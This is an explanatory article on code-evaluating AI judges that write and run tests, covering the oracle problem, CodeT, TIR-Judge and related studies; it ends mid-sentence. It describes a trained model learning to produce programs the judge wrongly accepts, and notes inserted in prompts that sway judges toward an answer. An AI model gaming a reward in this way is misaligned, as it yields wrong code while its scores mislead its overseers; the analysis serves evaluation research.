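# Judges that write and run tests before scoring generated code

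## The judge's task and the test oracle problem

Language models write code from descriptions in ordinary language, and that code can contain errors that a quick reading misses. A judge is a model, or an agent built around one, that receives the description (the specification) and a candidate program and returns a verdict or a score. An execution-free judge only reads the code, while an execution-based judge runs it in a sandbox, which keeps faulty code away from the rest of the machine, and bases its verdict on the results. An execution-based judge usually has to write its own tests, because most programming tasks do not come with any.

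Benchmarks and programming contests have hidden official tests that settle whether a submitted program is right, but preparing them takes skilled labour. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *From Code to Courtroom* about pass@k, a common measure of code generation that runs k generated programs against unit tests. Someone has to design a thorough test suite and set up the environment to run it. They found 42 studies that use language models as judges in software engineering, the earliest from 2023, and 27 deal with generated code. They define a judge as a function of four inputs: the type of evaluation (one item alone, a pair or a longer list), the criteria, the item itself, and optionally a reference such as a known correct solution. The judge returns a result and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. When the criterion is correctness and there is no reference,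 the judge has to work out for itself what a correct program would do.

### The loop on one small function

Suppose the specification reads: given a non-empty list of integers, return the second-largest distinct value, or None if the list has only one distinct value. The candidate program is this:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

An execution-based judge goes through six steps.

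1. It reads the specification. Two details matter: the list is never empty, and repeated values count once.
2. It chooses an input, say [5, 5, 3].
3. It states the expected output, 3.
4. It runs the candidate, which sorts the list into [3, 5, 5] and returns the second value from the end, 5.
5. It interprets the result. Since 5 is not 3, either the program or the expected output is wrong. The word "distinct" decides against the program.
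6. It gives a score: fail, or a fraction if it ran several tests.

The judge can make a mistake at any step. The candidate correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 3], so a judge that tested only that input would accept it. The candidate crashes on an empty list, but the specification rules out empty lists, so the crash is not a bug. A judge that overlooked "distinct" in step 3 would expect 5 for [5, 5, 3], and would therefore pass the faulty program and fail a correct one.

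A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes an incorrect program and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. Software testers have older terms for these errors, "miss" and "false alarm", which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* takes from decision theory. Researchers usually measure both errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with the results of official tests, which can also be wrong.

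How much each error matters depends on how the score is used. In best-of-N selection, for example, a system samples N candidates and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. Suppose a judge only accepts or rejects candidates, and it wrongly rejects 10% of correct programs and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 20 candidates in 100 are correct, it accepts 18 of them along with 8 of the 80 incorrect ones, so a program picked at random from those accepted is correct 69% of the time. If only 2 in 100 are correct, the figure drops to about 16%. On hard tasks, false acceptances are therefore the main problem, while false rejections matter little as long as the judge accepts at least one correct candidate.

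When a judge's score is used as a reward in training, the model gradually learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, including incorrect programs that its tests miss. False acceptances that were rare at the start can become common. In evaluation, where the score measures how good a model is, a judge that gets 10% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones wrong would credit a model that is right 20% of the time with 26%, and one that is right 80% of the time with 74%. The ranking of models is reliable only if these error rates are about the same for every model.

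### Where the expected output comes from

A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the observed output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey of 694 publications, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. By the time it was published, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating inputs automatically, but none of those advances supplied an oracle.

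The expected output is easy to work out for second_largest. It is harder for a function that counts the ways to cover an m × n board with dominoes. The answer for a 2 × 2 board is plainly 2, but the answer for an 8 × 8 board is 12,988,816, and finding it takes a formula or a program, which is itself a solution to the task. Elaine Weyuker wrote in 1982 about such "non-testable" programs, which people write to find answers they don't already know. A language-model judge has the same problem. If it cannot solve the task, its expected outputs on the interesting inputs are likely to be wrong, and if the same model wrote the candidate, it may well misread the task in the same way.

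Barr and colleagues define a test oracle D as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (a stimulus and the observations that follow) to true or false. "Partial" means that D need not have an answer for every sequence. They also define the ground truth G, an ideal oracle that always has the right answer, though nobody can know it except in trivial cases. For any sequence a, D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), and complete if G(a) implies D(a). An oracle that accepts a wrong run is therefore unsound, and one that rejects a correct run is incomplete. Their probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1, is the closest thing in the older literature to a judge's score.

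Their survey sorts oracles by the source of the knowledge.

A specified oracle relies on a formal statement of what the program must do. DAISTS, an early system for testing data structures, used equations. One equation stated that pushing an item onto a stack and then popping it off must give the original stack, unless the stack was already full. DAISTS ran both sides of the equation and compared the results. A mismatch meant a fault in the program or in the equation, and step 5 of the judge's loop has the same ambiguity. Nearly half of the publications, 317, concern specified oracles, but few real programs come with a formal specification, and a task description in English is not one. Barr and colleagues note that someone still has to extract a check from documentation, which they warn is often partial and ambiguous.

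That makes documentation a source of derived oracles, along with earlier versions of the program and relations between several runs of it. An implementation of the exponential function, for instance, should give e^a · e^−a = 1, whatever the two values are. The most enduring example of a derived oracle is the pseudo-oracle, which Davis and Weyuker introduced in 1981. It is an independent version of the same program, perhaps written by another team or in another language. The tester runs both versions on the same input and compares the outputs. A slow program that tries every placement of dominoes could check a fast one this way, on boards small enough for it to finish.

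A language model can easily write several programs for the same task, and *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) derives a lower bound on the model's error rate from how often such programs disagree. Let E be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a typical input, and I the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on it. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2E, so I ≤ 2E, and any disagreement shows that the model makes errors on the task. The experiment covered 16 models and two benchmarks of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task. Disagreement identified 69% of the tasks on which a model made errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, with no false alarms.

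In the remaining third of tasks, either the programs agreed even though some were wrong, or the sampled inputs didn't reveal the difference between them. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of correctness, especially when one model wrote every version and Davis and Weyuker's independence condition is met only nominally. The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. If a task accepts several answers, two correct programs can differ. Methods that have many programs vote on an answer have both limitations.

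An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the task. The standard example is a check for crashes. On the one-element list [7], the candidate above stops with an index error, and a tester can call that a fault without knowing that the correct answer is None. The same check misses the fault on [5, 5, 3], where the program returns a wrong number without crashing. It can also report a fault where there is none, since a crash may be acceptable or even desired in some systems.

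When none of this is available, a human tester looks at the output and decides whether it is correct. Much of the research tries to reduce that work, for instance by generating inputs that resemble real words, which people check faster and more accurately than random strings. Other researchers gave the job to crowds on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that the workers needed good documentation to tell right output from wrong. A language-model judge largely takes the human tester's place, so it also depends on what the documentation contains.

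### What the code does and what it should do

An assertion is the line of a test that states the expected result. A developer can derive it from the requirements, under which [5, 5, 3] should give 3. A tool can instead run the current program and record its output, even if that output is 5. EvoSuite, a widely used generator of Java tests, does this. Recorded outputs suit regression testing, which protects working code against later changes, but they are useless for judging new code because the program is certain to match its own output.

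Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, examined whether language models capture a program's actual or intended behaviour. They tested four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral) on code from 24 open-source Java repositories. They gave each model a method, the opening part of a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In some cases they had planted a small bug in the method. The bug does not change what the method is supposed to do, so a model that went by intended behaviour would accept a correct assertion equally often with or without the bug.

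All four models accepted correct assertions less often when the code beside them was buggy, by 6 to 16 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. With the whole class in the prompt, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions beside correct code and 39% beside buggy code, while Codestral accepted 81% and 72%. Replacing the names of tests and variables in human-written tests with test0, var0 and so on lowered accuracy by up to 15 points, so some of the models' apparent understanding of the intended behaviour comes from the names developers chose.

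These models are old, and their overall accuracy was so low that the drop accounts for only some of their errors. The study also leaves a gap that matters for judges, because the models wrote their own assertions only for correct code. Actual and intended behaviour coincide in correct code, so the results don't show which of the two the assertions followed.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, fill the gap with a newer model. They took 145 merged pull requests (sets of code changes) from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults in the functions each request changed. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model that saw both the original and the faulty function could write a test that caught it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code and the faulty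 new code, but not the correct new code, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It could revise the test over up to six turns until the test passed. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code and grouped the tests by the two results.

| Type of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
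| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5. A fault-enforcing test is the worst of the four kinds for a judge, because it leads the judge to accept the faulty program and reject the repaired one. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expect an exception. A human tester would probably have taken many of those exceptions as a sign of trouble, but the model wrote tests that require them.

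The set-up favours this result because the model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code, so a fault-revealing test could survive only if the model ran out of revisions. The model also had no description of the change beyond the code itself. A judge normally has a specification and is not told to make the program pass, so the ratio should not carry over unchanged. The reason for the failure does carry over. A model had caught every one of these faults when it could also see the correct version, which suggests that the test writer lacked information about the intended behaviour more than skill at writing tests.

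### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

A correct program must give an acceptable output on every legal input, meaning every input the specification allows. A single legal input that produces a wrong output, called a counterexample, proves the program incorrect no matter how many other tests it passes. For example, [5, 5, 3] proves second_largest incorrect even if the program has handled a million lists without repeats.

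A passing test shows that a program is correct only on the input tested. Davis and Weyuker open their paper by observing that programmers typically run a program on some test cases and consider it correct if the results are right. This inference is invalid, and no general method can replace it because, as Valentin and colleagues note, correctness on all inputs is undecidable.

Passing tests can support a statistical bound on a program's failure rate, but only if the inputs are drawn at random from those that users supply and every expected output is right. If the program fails on at least a fraction ε of those inputs, the chance that n random draws all pass is at most (1 − ε)^n. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 passes in a row. At the same confidence, ten passes rule out only failure rates above roughly 26%. A judge that picks a dozen inputs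 by hand and works out the expected outputs itself cannot guarantee either condition.

A counterexample, too, is valid only if the input is legal, the expected output is right, and the failure comes from the program, not from a missing library in the sandbox or a flaky test (one whose result changes between runs of the same code). A person or a second program can often check these conditions because they concern a single input. A judge can therefore give that input as evidence when it rejects a program, but when it accepts one, it can only list the inputs that revealed no failure.

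The quality of that list depends partly on when the judge writes its tests. If it writes them from the specification before seeing any candidate, it cannot copy a fault from the code into the tests, and it can run the same set on every candidate, which makes the scores comparable. But these tests are also generic. A judge that has not seen the call to `sorted` has no particular reason to try a list with repeats, beyond the general habit of testing edge cases.

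Alternatively, the judge can read the candidate first and write tests that target its weaknesses. For example, it may notice that `sorted(nums)[-2]` doesn't handle duplicates and immediately try `[5, 5, 3]`. This finds counterexamples faster, but it exposes the judge to the influence that Konstantinou and colleagues measured, and scores aren't comparable between candidates that face different tests. Showing the model the code is common in test generation. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) covers 20 approaches in which a language model writes the oracle, of which 75% include the program under test in the prompt, 30% include a specification and 20% include documentation.

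A judge can, though, use the candidate's code to choose a test's input, then work out the expected output from the specification alone, without seeing the code. This lets the judge aim tests at that particular code without encouraging it to copy the program's answer. It does not help with the domino problem, where the judge still has to work out how many tilings the board has.

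## Judges that read code and judges that run it

Running code takes a sandbox, tests and time, so an execution-based judge is worth using only if it performs better than a judge that reads the same code carefully. How well a judge evaluates code by reading it depends mostly on the model, but also on details of the prompt unrelated to the code.

### How well models judge code by reading it

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges that read code without running it on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. Only one answer in each pair is correct, and the judge has to pick it, so guessing scores 50%. Strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers, so many of the errors are subtle.

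The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge compares two programs for the same problem. In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also receives a faulty program and its error message, and compares two attempted fixes. In test generation (840 pairs), it compares two tests, each with an input and an expected output, and has to pick the one whose expected output is correct. A program counts as correct if it passes all the official tests.

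| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 59% | 59% | 49% |

The first four judges in the table are "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. All 17 thinking models averaged above 62% over the three tasks, and all nine others averaged below 60%. Size and special training mattered less. Qwen3-8B beat Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge and almost nine times as large. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher than 82%.

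The test-generation scores also matter for judges that run code, because those judges need tests with correct expected outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong test about one time in five when given only two, and a judge that writes its own tests has to work out the expected outputs without options to choose from.

Best-of-N selection is harder than choosing from a pair because the judge has to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five candidates per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a correct program in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the candidates, but in only 42% when Gemini had written them itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate as a judge fell similarly, from 73% to 44%, so the drop isn't only due to a model judging its own work. A stronger coding model tends to fail only on harder problems, and its incorrect programs probably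 look more like correct ones.

### What else sways a reader

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, tended to choose whichever answer came second. The figures in the table average over both orders, so they don't show this effect.

A five-point scale is a poor fit for a yes-or-no question like whether a program is correct. When Jiang and colleagues had judges rate each program separately from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two directly, about half the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen3-32B ranked 39% of the pairs correctly and 11% incorrectly, and gave equal scores to the other 49%. When its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time, slightly better than its 75% in direct comparison. Breaking the ties at random lowers its overall accuracy to 64%.

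Removing comments from the code lowered judges' average accuracy on code generation from 70.3% to 69.3%, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Accuracy was 71.4% when judges saw the whole response, including the text around the code. These effects are small, and explanatory text can legitimately help a reader follow an unfamiliar algorithm.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the same pairs to test cues that cannot help a judge identify the correct answer. They left the programs unchanged but added a short note to the prompt telling the judge something in the first answer's favour, for example that it was a refined revision, that 90% of developers preferred its style, or that it came from a well-known model. Including the order of the answers, they tested twelve kinds of cue. They then compared accuracy when the first answer was correct with accuracy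 when the second was.

The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code. One note described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. With that note, the judge chose correctly on code generation 93% of the time when the first answer was correct and 8% of the time when the second was. It therefore picked the first answer about 92% of the time, whether or not that answer was correct. Without any note, it chose correctly 61% and 44% of the time, so it already favoured the first answer.

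Larger models are also affected, but less so. Zhao and colleagues tested a GPT model through its API, with the correct answer always listed first. Oddly, its accuracy on test generation fell from 77% to 63% when the note credited the correct test to a well-known model. On code generation, calling the correct program a refined version raised accuracy from 80% to 89%. The note would presumably have helped an incorrect program in the same position too, so the increase doesn't show better judgement.

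Comments, notes and the order of the answers don't affect how code runs in a sandbox. They can still influence an execution-based judge if a language model chooses the tests or weighs the results.

### Adding a code interpreter

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to judges that compare two answers. Their evaluation agent, developed at Apple, first uses a language model to assess each answer, including whether running code might help judge it. If so, the agent sends the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write unit tests, run them in several rounds and draw a conclusion. A language model then receives the task, both answers and the interpreter's two conclusions, and picks the better answer. The agent also has tools for checking facts and arithmetic. When no tool seems useful, it returns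 the verdict of an ordinary judge, which is also the baseline in the experiments.

The code experiment used 310 competition-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. Each pair contained a problem's reference solution and a GPT-4 program that failed the tests. The four baseline judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, each given a one-line request to pick the better answer, and two widely used judges with more elaborate set-ups, AlpacaEval 2.0 (on GPT-4 Turbo) and ArenaHard (on GPT-4o). The results are averages over five runs.

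All four baselines did worse than guessing, choosing the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, and all four improved with the agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 31% to 71%, and ArenaHard from 38% to 72%.

These gains overstate what running the code contributed. Every incorrect program came from GPT-4 and every correct one from the APPS collection, and the baselines, all OpenAI models, apparently preferred GPT-4's style. A judge that ignored style and guessed would have scored 50%. So 12 points of ArenaHard's 34-point gain only bring it back to chance, and the other 22 are better evidence that the interpreter found real faults. The four improvements are also not independent, because Findeis and colleagues reused the agent's runs across baselines, and the agent fell back on the baseline's verdict for only 0.2% of these problems.

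On easy tasks from HumanEval, where judges based on GPT-4-class models were already right on more than 97% of pairs, adding the agent lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect noise from the code-execution pipeline. When a judge that only reads code is almost always right, a faulty test is much more likely to overturn a correct verdict than to fix a wrong one.

Giving GPT-4o the code interpreter and web search through the standard API, without the agent's fixed steps, also brought no notable improvement on any of four datasets, including the APPS pairs. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o often stopped giving its verdict in the required format. These models are several generations old, and newer ones have had far more training in tool use, so fixed steps may well be less necessary now.

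### A judge trained to run code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to decide when to run code. Their TIR-Judge alternates between reasoning, writing Python and reading the output, with up to three runs before it gives a verdict. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples, and gave full reward only if the verdict was right, the answer was in the required format and the code ran without errors. One version, Distill, first imitated judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other, Zero, learned only from its own attempts.

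They report gains over text-only reasoning judges of up to 6.4% when the judge scores answers one at a time and 7.7% when it compares two. The seven benchmarks behind those figures cover mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions as well as code. The next table shows accuracy on three sets of code pairs: CodeJudgeBench, pairs based on MBPP, and the code part of RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models. RRM is a text-only reasoning judge.

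| Judge | Runs code | CodeJudgeBench | MBPP pairs | RM-Bench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | no | 60.8% | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | yes | 54.9% | 54.3% | 60.8% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | yes | 70.0% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | yes | 69.3% | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| RRM-7B | no | 63.4% | 61.2% | 56.7% |
| RRM-32B | no | 76.3% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 66.5% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
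| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 66.3% | 85.2% | 69.5% |

The top two rows differ only in whether the model could run code, and running it made the untrained judge worse on all three sets. Only about 5% of its code had syntax errors, so most of the drop probably came from tests that ran but misled the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing either, and lost more than 10 points on RM-Bench code. Xu and colleagues trace some of Gemini's losses to a limit on the number of runs, because it sometimes kept calling the tool and never reached a verdict.

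After training, the same 8B model scored 5 to 11 points higher than its untrained, text-only version. Not all of that gain comes from running code, because the training also taught the model to judge. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge that could run code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. Some of the reasoning questions concern mathematics and science, so the size of this advantage can't be taken as the gain for judging code. The section on ARBITER returns to the comparison of one model with and without tools.

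Two other results suggest that longer or stronger reasoning can help a judge as much as running code. RRM-32B, which never runs code, beats both 8B versions of TIR-Judge on all three code sets, although it has four times as many parameters. Xu and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, but Jiang and colleagues left it on, and Qwen3-8B scored 71% on their code-generation pairs without any tools, about the same as TIR-Judge. The prompts and procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similar scores are a reason not to credit the whole gain to execution.

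The case for TIR-Judge is stronger in best-of-N selection on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,139 tasks that use many software libraries. One DeepSeek-Coder sample per task solved 285 tasks. Selecting among several samples with RRM-7B solved 379, and selecting with TIR-Judge-Zero 8B solved 448. Both judges compared the same programs in pairs, so the 69 additional tasks come from better choices. Running code may be most useful for library calls, because the judge can see what each function returns instead of having to remember it.

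### Tracing a program in text and running it

A judge that cannot run a program can still trace it, working through an example step by step and writing down the value of each variable, to predict the output that a sandbox run would produce. If the judge gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, a trace of n steps is entirely right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.999, that is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A contest program can easily take millions of steps on a large input, so tracing works only on small inputs.

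Judges that reason only in text can miscount. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 occurrences of "O". Untrained Qwen3-8B counted 23 in the first answer and 20 in the second, then stated that the second had more and preferred it. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python that counted 58 and 60. It also found that the second letter was not entirely in capitals, and correctly chose the first.

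Accurate tracing also depends on correct assumptions about the language. Suppose a specification says that halves must round up, and the candidate calls Python's `round`. A judge that traces the code carefully but evaluates `round(2.5)` as 3 will accept the program. Running the call gives 2, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number.

A judge that reads code can consider many inputs at once, such as every list with a repeated largest value in the case of `second_largest`. It can also recognize code that would be too slow on larger inputs. For example, a program that tries every subset of its input finishes instantly on 10 items, but 40 items would mean about a trillion subsets. When a judge runs code, a failure can come from the sandbox rather than the program.

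Reading code is therefore useful for spotting a possible fault and finding an input that should expose it, while running the code shows what it does with that input. Neither provides the expected output, which may be why tools hurt the untrained judges. They could run tests easily but were less reliable at writing good ones.

### Reward models that never run the code

The strongest argument against running code is that reward models have learned to predict the results. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for about 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. They counted a program as good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. They also added solutions to other problems as bad examples, so that well-written code for the wrong task would score low.

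The model gives each program c for a problem q a score r(q, c). Its training uses pairs of a good program c⁺ and a bad one c⁻, and treats the probability that the good one wins as

P(c⁺ beats c⁻) = σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training raises this probability for the pairs in the data.

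Zhu and colleagues then trained a code-writing model using the score as the reward instead of test results. Code that does not parse gets a reward of 0, and all other code gets ln(1 + eʳ), which is always positive. Without this rule, a reward model may give a high score to code that looks plausible but cannot run. The table shows the average percentage of programs that pass the official tests of four benchmarks, for two model sizes and three sets of training problems.

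| Training problems | 8B, rewarded by tests | 8B, rewarded by CodeScaler | 14B, rewarded by tests | 14B, rewarded by CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.0 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| KodCode | 33.5 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| rStarCoder | 35.4 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

CodeScaler's reward gave the better average in all six comparisons, which is surprising for a model trained to imitate test results. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer scale. A reward based on tests is either pass or fail, so when every sampled program fails a hard problem, they all get the same reward and the model being trained learns nothing from them. CodeScaler can still rank one failed attempt above another. On KodCode and rStarCoder, where the problems and tests are synthetic, the tests are also weaker, so they are easier for the reward model to outperform.

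Execution is still needed, because CodeScaler's labels came from running code against verified tests, but this happened before training rather than during it. The DeepCoder row is also the most favourable case for CodeScaler, which had already learned from programs for the same problems. In the other two rows, the problems are less familiar and its advantage is between 0.6 and 2.2 points.

Other execution-free reward models did much worse in the same role. With the DeepCoder problems, the 8B model scored 29.3 when trained with a general-purpose reward model from Skywork, 33.2 with AceCodeRM, a specialised one, and 37.0 with tests. A reward model can therefore replace tests only if it is accurate enough on the programs that the model in training writes. A poor reward model can raise a program's score for features unrelated to correctness, whereas even poor tests reject a program because of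 a definite result from running it.

CodeScaler can also use problems that have no tests. With the DeepCoder problems alone, the 8B model averaged 38.6. When Zhu and colleagues added synthetic problems, for a total of 44,000, the average rose to 39.6. They present this as a gain of 14.6 points over the base model, but the added problems contributed about one point of it.

### What the extra accuracy costs

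A reward model such as CodeScaler reads each candidate once and outputs a score. A thinking judge writes a long analysis before giving its verdict. A judge that compares programs in pairs needs at least N − 1 comparisons to find a winner among N candidates. To compare one pair, Apple's agent makes at least five model calls (two to assess the programs, two to test them and one to decide), while its baseline makes one. The interpreter may also run several rounds of tests within a single call.

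Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler selects programs about as well as methods based on generated unit tests, with a tenth of the latency. The difference in latency depends on how much text the judge writes as well as on the sandbox. Xu and colleagues found that TIR-Judge took no longer than text-only reasoning judges, because its training had favoured short reasoning and few runs, and a short Python program can replace a long reasoning trace. Training cost only about $690 for the Zero version and $340 for Distill. Contest programs need little more than a Python interpreter, but for a whole repository the judge also has to install the project and its dependencies, which is one reason execution-free judges of patches exist.

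A system can also read every candidate and run only the most promising. If reading takes a tenth as long as testing, then reading 100 candidates and testing the top 10 takes a fifth as long as testing all 100. On hard problems, only one or two of the 100 programs may be correct, and the system will miss them if it ranks them below tenth after reading.

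## When the program and the test may both be wrong: CodeT and its successors

When a candidate program fails a judge-written test, either of them may be at fault. Suppose that 70% of programs and 80% of tests are correct, and that their errors are independent. A correct program always passes a correct test, and an incorrect program fails one half the time. A wrong test fails any program 90% of the time. A failure can then happen in three ways:

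| Program | Test | Share of pairs | Chance of failure | Share of pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | 14% | 90% | 12.6% |
| incorrect | correct | 24% | 50% | 12.0% |
| incorrect | wrong | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |

Failures make up 30% of all pairs. The program is incorrect in 17.4 of those 30 percentage points, so after one failure it is incorrect with probability 0.58. The test is wrong in 18 of the 30, a probability of 0.60. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because sometimes both are wrong. If a judge rejected every program after one failed test, 42% of its rejections would be false.

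More runs help distinguish the two explanations. If a second, independently written program also fails the test, the probability that the test is wrong rises to 0.90. If the first program instead fails a second, independent test, the probability that the program is incorrect rises to 0.82. With many programs and tests, a judge can record which programs pass which tests in a table, called a pass matrix, and look for the explanation that fits it best.

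### How CodeT chooses a program

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced the best-known method of this kind at Microsoft. It has five steps.

1. A language model writes many programs for the same problem, 100 of them for each HumanEval problem.
2. The same model writes tests. Its prompt contains the function's header with an empty body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word `assert`, which the model completes with an input and an expected output. It does this 100 times per problem, and CodeT keeps up to five tests each time.
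3. A sandbox runs every program on every test.
4. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and returns any program from the group with the highest score.

In the earlier task, a program must return the second-largest distinct value in a list, or None if there is only one distinct value. Programs A and B are correct. C is `sorted(nums)[-2]`, which counts repeats as separate values. D is `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, which handles repeats but crashes if there is only one distinct value. E returns None for a one-element list and otherwise does the same as C. The model also writes five tests, and the last is wrong because the answer for [9, 9, 1] is 1.

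| Program | [1, 2, 3] → 2 | [5, 5, 3] → 3 | [7] → None | [4, 4] → None | [9, 9, 1] → 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| C | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| D | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| E | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |

A and B form a group with a score of 2 × 4 = 8. E scores 3, and C and D score 2 each. CodeT therefore returns A or B, even though both fail one of the tests.

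CodeT adapts RANSAC, a 1981 algorithm for fitting a model to data with many outliers. It assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples, and that incorrect programs vary so much that two of them rarely behave alike by chance.

### A shared misreading

Now suppose the model often overlooks "distinct". A and B are still correct, but the other three programs behave like E. The model also makes this mistake in two of its five tests, which expect 5 for [5, 5, 3] and 4 for [4, 4]. The other three tests are correct: [1, 2, 3] → 2, [7] → None and [9, 9, 1] → 1.

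The correct programs pass the three correct tests, for a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The incorrect programs pass four tests, including both wrong ones, for a score of 3 × 4 = 12, and CodeT returns one of them. With ten times as many programs and tests in the same proportions, the scores would be 600 and 1,200, so more sampling does not help.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a case like this in HumanEval. The task was to sort a list in an order that depends on whether the sum of its first and last values is odd or even, but the sum appeared in the description as "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up every value in the list and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three programs correctly added just the first and last values and passed 158 tests, but scored 474. Counting passed tests alone would have picked the right group here. In another of their cases, it would have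 picked the wrong group, because 61 correct programs passed 218 tests while 30 incorrect ones passed 226.

Such failures were common with code-cushman-001, the model in these examples. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, it wrote at least one correct program that was not in the top group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 20% of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases, missing import statements and similar issues, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

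CodeT was a large improvement at the time. With code-davinci-002, then OpenAI's strongest code model, a randomly chosen program solved 47.0% of HumanEval problems, while the program CodeT chose solved 65.8%. The success rate rose from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP and from 27.2% to 34.6% on the introductory problems in APPS, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% on the APPS competition problems. Selection could still improve even on HumanEval, where the 100 samples generated for each problem included a correct program for 92.1% of problems.

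Better tests helped weaker models considerably. The 6.7-billion-parameter InCoder solved 34.4% of MBPP problems when CodeT used tests InCoder had written, and 50.3% when code-davinci-002 wrote them. The number of tests mattered less. With code-davinci-002, ten tests per problem were enough to reach 56.5% on HumanEval. Needing fewer tests saves compute, especially on longer problems, where each test takes more compute to write. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which used CodeT as a baseline, allowed it up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter official tests, but only 100 on the harder LiveCodeBench.

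### B4 and the most probable explanation

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb, and nothing guarantees that multiplying the two counts is the best use of the pass matrix. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, worked out what the best use would be. They look for the division of programs and tests into correct and incorrect that is most probable given the pass matrix. By Bayes' theorem,

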